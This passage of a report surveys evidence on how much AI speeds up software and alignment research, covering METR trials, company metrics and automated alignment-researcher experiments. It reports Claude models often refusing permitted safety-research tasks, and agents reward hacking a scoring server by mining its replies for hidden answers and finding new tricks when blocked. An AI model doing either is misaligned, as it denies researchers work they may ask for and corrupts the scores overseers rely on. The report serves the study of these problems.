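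Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers didn't finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR lists several ways to redesign the trial. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but make the trial less realistic. Randomising people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or nothing, would also keep developers from choosing which tasks to include. But even more of them might refuse, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

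### Faster work and more valuable work

The comparison is also complicated because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, though the project hardly needs it. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

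Suppose a researcher has 20 working days. She spends 15 on her main study and 5 using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 15 days by hand. All this work would have taken 30 days without AI, so her speedup is 1.5. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and spent all 20 days on the study. If the dashboard is worth 7 days of work on the study, AI has raised the value of her output by 10%, from 20 days' worth to 22. The gain in value can also exceed the speedup if AI makes possible a task that is worth more than anything she could have done by hand. Leike expects gains of this kind in alignment research.

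Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the months when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown in other people. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only around 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR recommends that companies instead ask managers or productivity specialists, who might judge employees' gains more soberly than the employees do.

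### A company that asked for twice the output

Field studies can follow more people for longer than a trial, but they need another way to separate the effect of AI from other changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set its engineers a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI within a year. The company counted merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging it adds them to the project. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

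Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase could have happened without AI, so He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 40 while those colleagues go from 20 to 27, the estimated effect is 2/1.35, or 1.48 times. The study's main estimate from the actual data, at April 2026 levels of AI use, was 1.46 times.

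That number is uncertain because the estimated gain depends on the method. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the standard method gave a gain of 1.42 times. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these two methods wrongly attribute gains from AI to general changes over time. The gain began at about 12% and grew as people used AI more. But models also improved during those months, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

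The extra pull requests seem to be real work. Pull requests became larger, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. But human review didn't keep pace. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By these figures, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

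Coarse measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that neither measure would detect hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain. A lenient reviewer, for example, can keep the merge rate high even when the code is poor. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. Other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

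### From code to released software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains past that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a non-adopter who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier date because many people now use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year would include some of them.

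The study estimated the effects of three kinds of tool separately and added them up. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents write code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer records, and a release is a version of the software packaged for others to use. The figures show the increase five to seven months after adoption (weeks 21 to 30). Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

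| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

The headline comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases is slightly unfair because the total for releases leaves out autonomous agents. But the drop is about as steep for interactive agents alone, which raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Among the interactive tools with separate results, only Claude Code clearly raised releases. Its users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases.

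The commit and release figures also come from different groups. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to drop everyone who had released nothing before adopting AI, which was most of the sample. Since the busiest developers gained least from AI in commits, some of the fall between the two figures could come from comparing different people. But the researchers found the same pattern when they analysed developers by how active they had been, so this is less likely to explain all of the fall.

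People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, raised them by 23%. Both effects are far below the 109% for interactive agents, but a bias as large as the Docker effect would matter for the 20% gain in releases.

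New apps have become more common on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks between stages. Their model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor replacement for the work of reviewing and combining it. In the earlier example, where engineering is 40% of a project and becomes ten times faster, an elasticity of 0.25 would make the whole project 1.70 times faster. That is close to the 1.56 of Amdahl's law and well below the 2.51 of the Cobb-Douglas case. The estimate assumes that developers don't move effort to the later stages, and it comes from software, so it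 is only weak evidence of how well experiments replace thought in alignment research.

### Which limits apply to research

Review limits research at least as much as it limits software development. In the honesty project, a reviewer has to check the choice of comparison model as well as the script. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research and development code from 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests, which is a lower bound on AI use. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a small number of people with many AI-written pull requests probably account for it. These rates don't measure how carefully people reviewed the code.

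The stages after review differ more. An alignment team rarely has to release its code or maintain it for years, and much of the code is new and written for one study. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. AI may therefore speed up research coding more than the average figures suggest.

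On the other hand, a research team needs its experiments to finish and its conclusions to be right, and faster coding doesn't shorten training runs or arguments about what a result means. Bugs in research code can also be harder to notice. A serious bug in a product tends to make something fail, and someone reverts the change. If the script in the honesty project counts vague replies as honest, it still runs without an error and produces a believable fall from 30% to 12%. A steady rate of reverted changes is therefore less reassuring for research code than for products.

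Researchers choose what to study much as developers choose what to build. The flat use of new apps suggests that running many more experiments could add little if teams don't choose them better. The analogy is imperfect, because app developers compete for a limited audience, while an experiment that nobody else reads can still keep a team from pursuing a bad idea.

### The trial that would answer the question

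A limited search found no trial comparing alignment or machine-learning researchers working with and without AI, and the nearest trials come from other fields. The registry entry for *AI Usage in Research and Attitudes Towards AI* describes the AI Replication Games of 2024, in which organisers randomly assigned people replicating published research to work with or without AI. This tests how AI affects the checking of finished studies more than original research. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) have registered a randomised trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, that will give early-career economists an AI research tool and count the papers they submit and publish over about two years. This trial covers whole projects, but counting papers doesn't measure whether their conclusions are sound.

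A trial for alignment could give researchers the same set of four-week projects, so that nobody can keep projects out of the trial, and randomly assign each project to one of three conditions: no AI, AI only for writing and running code, or AI for everything. Researchers would log their time by activity. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much of a coding speedup carries through to the whole project. Comparing the last two would show whether AI also helps with design and interpretation, which is the part relevant to transfer. If too many people refused to work without AI, the organisers could drop that condition and still run the second comparison.

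They would also have to measure quality. For some projects, they could know the answer in advance. In the honesty project, for example, they might give researchers a model deliberately trained to give vague replies and record whether the researchers report that it is more honest. For the other projects, experts could grade the conclusions without knowing which condition each came from. Because the projects would be assigned, measuring how well researchers choose questions would require a separate test.

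The main obstacle is the amount of researcher time needed. If we assume that the natural logarithm of project time has a standard deviation of 0.7, a comparison needs about 47 projects in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup at the 5% significance level. At four weeks per project, those 94 projects would take one researcher roughly eight years. Detecting a 1.2-fold speedup would take about 232 projects in each condition, or nearly 40 years of researcher time. Forecasting each project's difficulty in advance, as Becker and colleagues did, would reduce these numbers.

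A company could more cheaply use its own records to date each researcher's first use of AI tools and track how many studies they finish, as He and colleagues did with pull requests. That method needs a comparison group of people who have not yet adopted AI, and there may be hardly any left at a company where Claude already writes almost all the research code.

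## Company records and researchers' own accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI can measure things that outside trials can't, such as how many lines of code their staff merge and in how many sessions an agent finishes a task. They also decide what to count and publish. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Both companies have since published much more.

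### How much code Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company's software can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. This wider count is more relevant to alignment research, since the scripts in the honesty project would serve one study and might never reach production.

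The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much it speeds up engineers. An engineer who used to write 100 lines and now has Claude write 80% of their code could be merging 500 lines or still only 100. Anthropic therefore also reports volume. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity.

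Together the two figures suggest that the 80% is too low. If a fifth of the lines were not Claude's, those lines would come to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing 60% more code by hand than they did then, so machines probably produced much of that fifth too.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds, using a separate Claude model to judge whether the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one such task, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it little more than some text and access to the cluster, and it found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

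That task was open-ended, but its success was easy to check because everyone could see whether the jobs stopped crashing. A misread experiment has no such visible result to check against. If Claude concluded that the honesty training had worked and the researcher agreed, the session would need no corrections, and the judge might count it as a success even if both were wrong.

### Work that Claude "leads"

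In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so most was still at the "collaborates" level, and no measured area had reached AL5.

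The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

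Using Claude to rate Claude's share of the work is a weakness, though it isn't clear which way it would bias the result. People could check the ratings by scoring a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's. The choice of records may matter more for research. A week of deciding whether a question is worth studying leaves fewer traces in Slack than a week of debugging, so the sample could under-represent the work that AI helps with least.

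The rise from under 1% to 26% probably also looks steeper than the underlying change. Even if Claude's role in a kind of task grows steadily, the task counts as AL3 until it crosses the threshold for AL4, so many kinds of task near the threshold can switch within a few months. The levels also describe how much direction a person gives, not how fast or how well the work gets done.

### OpenAI's research intern

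OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the definition leaves the fuzzy parts of research to them.

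The supporting evidence is mostly about how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. The median researcher, ranked by use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort, including time agents spend on bad ideas.

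OpenAI's data on agents' success rates are more relevant to the question. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave agents by how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had completed them. Success generally rose from January to July, but in the last six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts small corrections and changes of direction alike, so this figure doesn't show how much work people did.

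The results also exclude every task whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. This is reasonable for measuring reliability, but it removes many of the tasks on which competent people would disagree. For example, the data would include an agent's attempts to fix a crashed job but probably not its interpretation of an ambiguous honesty result.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This is only weak evidence that agents do little of the deciding, because a good decision can take one sentence to write and thousands of lines of code to carry out.

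OpenAI expects the pace of research to rise less than these measures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

### From faster work to faster progress

METR studied how all this has affected the pace of progress. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 key staff and published their conclusions in November. They compared recent growth in benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, with growth before October 2025. This comparison measures something different from an employee's own speedup, and the table shows how far apart the estimates are.

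| Estimate of the speedup at Anthropic | Value | What became faster |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | 4 (median) | Each person's output with Claude Mythos Preview, against no AI |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Under 2 | Anthropic's research, against the same work without AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's AI development |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Growth in benchmark scores |
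| Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 (average) | Each person's output with the strongest internal model |
| METR, November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Gains on well-defined tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the figure for the Risk Report, and the blogger thezvi gives the one for Opus 5.5 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Haiku figure is in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and The Indian Express reports the Slack polls.

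The company-level estimates differ less than they first appear to. The Opus 5.5 card found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, while METR put the total acceleration at about a doubling, with roughly 80% of it due to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI's part would be less than a doubling. METR also counted newer unreleased models, which raised the benchmark-based estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

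In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

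The staff polls are much harder to interpret. The March poll asked research staff about output on projects they would have worked on anyway, so that extra work such as unneeded dashboards would not count. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than reported, since people tend to overestimate their own speedup. METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

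Individual gains also don't necessarily lead to company-wide gains. By Amdahl's law, if AI made some of the research 12 times faster and the rest no faster, it would have to speed up about 55% of the work to double the overall pace. The remaining 45% would then take up nearly all the time. *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck of this kind once Claude was producing much more code, and that staff had far more new ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

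METR's result is still the strongest sign that AI's help with engineering carries over to research results. It measures how good the models became, which depends on everything from choosing experiments to running them. But a company whose engineers merge 8 times as much code is improving its models only about twice as fast. That comparison is rough, because the computing power available for experiments also limits progress.

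It also applies only to capabilities research. Infobae notes METR's caveat that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may overstate the real improvement. But it could also understate future acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks. An alignment version would need scores that people accept as a fair measure of alignment, which is much of what Bowkis and colleagues say is missing.

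Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

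### Do the companies count alignment research separately?

None of these speedup figures separates alignment from capabilities research. Anthropic's index and code share combine the two. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and gives no separate figures for its alignment staff. It says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", which assumes a good deal of transfer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warned in March 2026 that existing data might not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposed measures that would show this.

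The exception is a measure of computing power. Anthropic found that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI agents directed. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work, a category somewhat broader than alignment research.

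Safety work accounts for 6% of all computing power but 12% of the computing power that agents direct, so agents direct a larger share of safety computing than of the rest. For example, if agents direct 30 of every 100 units, they direct 3.6 of the 6 units used for safety work (60%) and 26.4 of the other 94 (28%). The ratio between these shares is roughly two to one whatever total one assumes for the agents.

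This could mean that agents are more useful in safety research than in capabilities research, which would support the view that coding measures understate how much they help. A simpler explanation is that capabilities research includes training runs that use a great deal of computing power and that people probably control closely, while safety experiments are usually smaller. Anthropic warns that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, so neither percentage measures the effort that goes into it.

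Surveys of alignment staff seem to exist, but they aren't public. According to thezvi, the data METR received included internal surveys of self-reported gains from AI, broken down by team. If the alignment teams answered them, Anthropic could already compare their estimates with those of the people who train its models. An earlier Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers mentions the Alignment & Safety team only as using Claude to build data visualizations. These make results easier to read, but the team still has to interpret them.

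### What alignment researchers report

In *LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?* (2024), Abram Demski compared his experience of asking models for help with coding and with alignment research. The code was sometimes junk, but he could keep pointing out the problems until it worked. When he asked about technical alignment questions, he got garbage. The models of 2024 are a poor guide to current ones, but the contrast shows why feedback matters. When a program fails to run, the programmer can see where to look next, which usually isn't possible with a bad argument about alignment.

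*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* was more optimistic and gave the steps in detail. The researcher who wrote it had once thought that a tenfold speedup in safety research would need AI so capable that it might try to take over, but changed their mind after looking at how their team spent its time. They still thought that good ideas were the main bottleneck.

The team was working on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's internal workings into parts that people might understand. After each round of tests, it either ran more tests or redesigned the training. It had more than 20 candidate loss functions (the scores that training tries to minimise) and other possible adjustments to training. The team needed to know which settings worked best and how they affected one another, so searching for the best combination was not enough. Running every combination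 at once would have taken too long and produced more results than people could read.

The researcher planned to get a speedup of 3 to 5 times by giving this loop to a large fleet of agents. Each agent would run only a few rounds alone, because models of the time tended to go off track after that. People would review a selected list of results and ideas and decide where to look next. The researcher expected most of the gain to come from faster rounds of testing. The models would probably be bad at redesigning the training method, but a strong researcher who saw several of their suggestions might still get an idea from one.

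Reaching a speedup of 10 would require models that can run more rounds unaided and also offer better ideas and analysis. By Amdahl's law, if ideas and interpretation take up more than a tenth of the time on a research agenda, faster experiments alone can't speed it up tenfold, however many agents are running.

The researcher considered their own work more conceptual than most safety research, so they expected other projects to gain even more. When they later cut their estimate, they attributed the error to generalising too far from their most recent work. They still thought they had originally underestimated the speedup, but by less than they had thought before the cut. A commenter agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time on tedious work but doubted that this work was easy to automate. The commenter had got faster by building better infrastructure, and expected to gain more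 from that than from handing work to agents.

Forecasts by people in the field have also been too low. thezvi recalls that Greenblatt, who has studied AI's shortcomings closely, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's estimate is well above that, but it doesn't contradict his observations about work that is hard to check, since the benchmark index covers little of that work.

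### When a model refuses the work

An agent may decline an alignment task that it is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, how much freedom the model had and whether the work threatened to replace the model. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety research tasks. They gave reasons such as concern about the direction of the research, its scope, or their own involvement in training themselves.

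Alignment research is likely to raise these concerns more often than ordinary software work does. In the honesty project, the team might want to deliberately train a model to lie, to check whether its test catches the lies. Out of context, that request looks like an attempt to build a dishonest AI. Coding benchmarks contain few such requests, so a model can score well on them and still refuse part of an alignment team's work.

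Even a modest refusal rate noticeably slows a project. Suppose engineering makes up 40% of a project and AI does it ten times faster, but refuses a fifth of it, which a person then does at the old speed. Engineering as a whole is then only 3.6 times faster, and the project's speedup falls from 1.56 to 1.40. Researchers could recover some of the lost speedup by explaining the purpose of the task or switching to another model, though both take time.

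The problem seems to have eased in some later models. The Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Opus 4.7 preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and reported refusal rates close to zero for Mythos Preview and the Opus 4.7 preview. When refusals do occur, delegation probably makes them harder to manage, because a person supervising dozens of agents may learn about a refusal only when part of the experiment turns out to be missing.

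## Agents working on alignment problems that have a score

When a program can score attempts at an alignment problem, a team can have agents propose methods, run experiments and analyse the results, then compare the agents' scores with those of human researchers. Anthropic has published two experiments of this kind, and Google DeepMind used an automated search while building monitors for its Gemini models. These studies are the most direct evidence that skill at coding and machine-learning engineering carries over to alignment work, but in all of them people chose the problem and built the test before the agents started.

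### Weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Anthropic calls such agents automated alignment researchers. The weak model, or teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. The student had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

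The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy on test questions, C is the strong student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is its accuracy after training with the method under test. Suppose, for illustration, that W is 60% and C is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

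Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or about $22 per hour of agent time.

Each agent had its own isolated workspace, which held the researchers' code for the older methods. The agent sent its predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR, and it could read the other agents' findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and left the rest to the agents. In trial runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they were free to choose their own steps, they ran a small test of a doubtful idea before committing to a full training run, as an experienced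 researcher would.

The comparison with people gives the agents an advantage. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' 800. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the researchers' code. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. Nobody has tested this, and at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, 800 hours of work would cost $120,000 before any computing. This objection casts doubt on whether the agents are better researchers than people. It matters less for how much they would help a team, since running many experiments cheaply is most of what they offer.

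### One of the agents' methods

One method, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one reply each time. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, based on signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It has no correct answers to check against, so it picks the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels.

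Next, it combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own estimate using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A. On examples like this one, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. The strong model estimates a 30% chance that A is better. The odds for A are then (0.3/0.7) × (0.7/0.4) = 0.75, a probability of 43%, so the corrected label slightly favors B. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's answers to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats the cycle once more.

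A statistician would recognise every step. Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas are still understandable, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports OpenAI's old belief that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, at least when the ideas worth reading have already been selected by score.

The method is also an imperfect analogy for people supervising a more capable AI, because it relies on the strong model's first opinion. That is reasonable for a small model with no motive to mislead anyone, but a person supervising a system that might be scheming could not assume it had no such motive.

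### Where the methods stopped working

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects fitting to the test questions. To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of the best to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best score from a method that people had tuned. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

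The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. It failed at its first step, because the model's untrained judgments of which reply was better were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for these judgments poorly, since they tried only a one-word choice between A and B.

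The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. That overstates the evidence, which covers only one method and one way of asking. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the top ones, and its score of 0.78 is well below 0.97. Still, nobody has yet shown that any of these methods helps with a model that people use.

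The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising their scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the test. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answer without any help from the teacher. Others built on the random runs that happened to score best, or used the scoring server's replies to work out hidden answers. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

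Researchers usually expose such shortcuts by testing on harder or unfamiliar questions. Here, though, the harder mathematics and code questions had the same regularities, so the shortcuts still scored well. The researchers therefore let the agents optimise only on the chat data, which was harder to exploit.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second experiment was closer to an alignment team's routine work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, and for each behaviour the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

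| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to match a user's belief | Users who push back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | An agent that uses software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Other games from the same collection |
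| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | A different regulation, from the same benchmark |
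| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Some of these hidden tests differ from the practice tests much more than others do. The hidden test for prompt injection has a new setting, an agent that uses tools, while the one for power-seeking only changes the games.

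For each failure, four agents surveyed the published methods, then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A separate model read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and another program scored the trained model. The task resembles PostTrainBench with safety scores in place of ability scores, so gains in post-training skill should carry over to it fairly directly.

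The score is based on the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes on each benchmark. If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their score was the geometric mean of these fractions (the nth root of the product of n fractions). A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. Using the geometric mean keeps an agent from neglecting one benchmark to excel at the others.

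Chen and colleagues report that the leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to draw out a behaviour and another judges the transcript. The Petri result is the strongest of these because the researchers didn't use Petri to choose the methods. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, their results did not generalise.

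Deception is the failure most closely related to the honesty project. The agents had to train a small Google model to keep stating facts it had learned when the prompt pressured it to say otherwise. Their best method trained the model on its own honest answers and used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model couldn't score well by contradicting everything. The best human proposal used the same basic mechanism. Its author also planned to check that the model didn't hedge more, because a model that stops expressing beliefs can look safer while being less honest. The honesty project had this problem with vague replies, and the author anticipated it before running any experiments.

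### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The team implemented every idea, trained the model with three random starting points, and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

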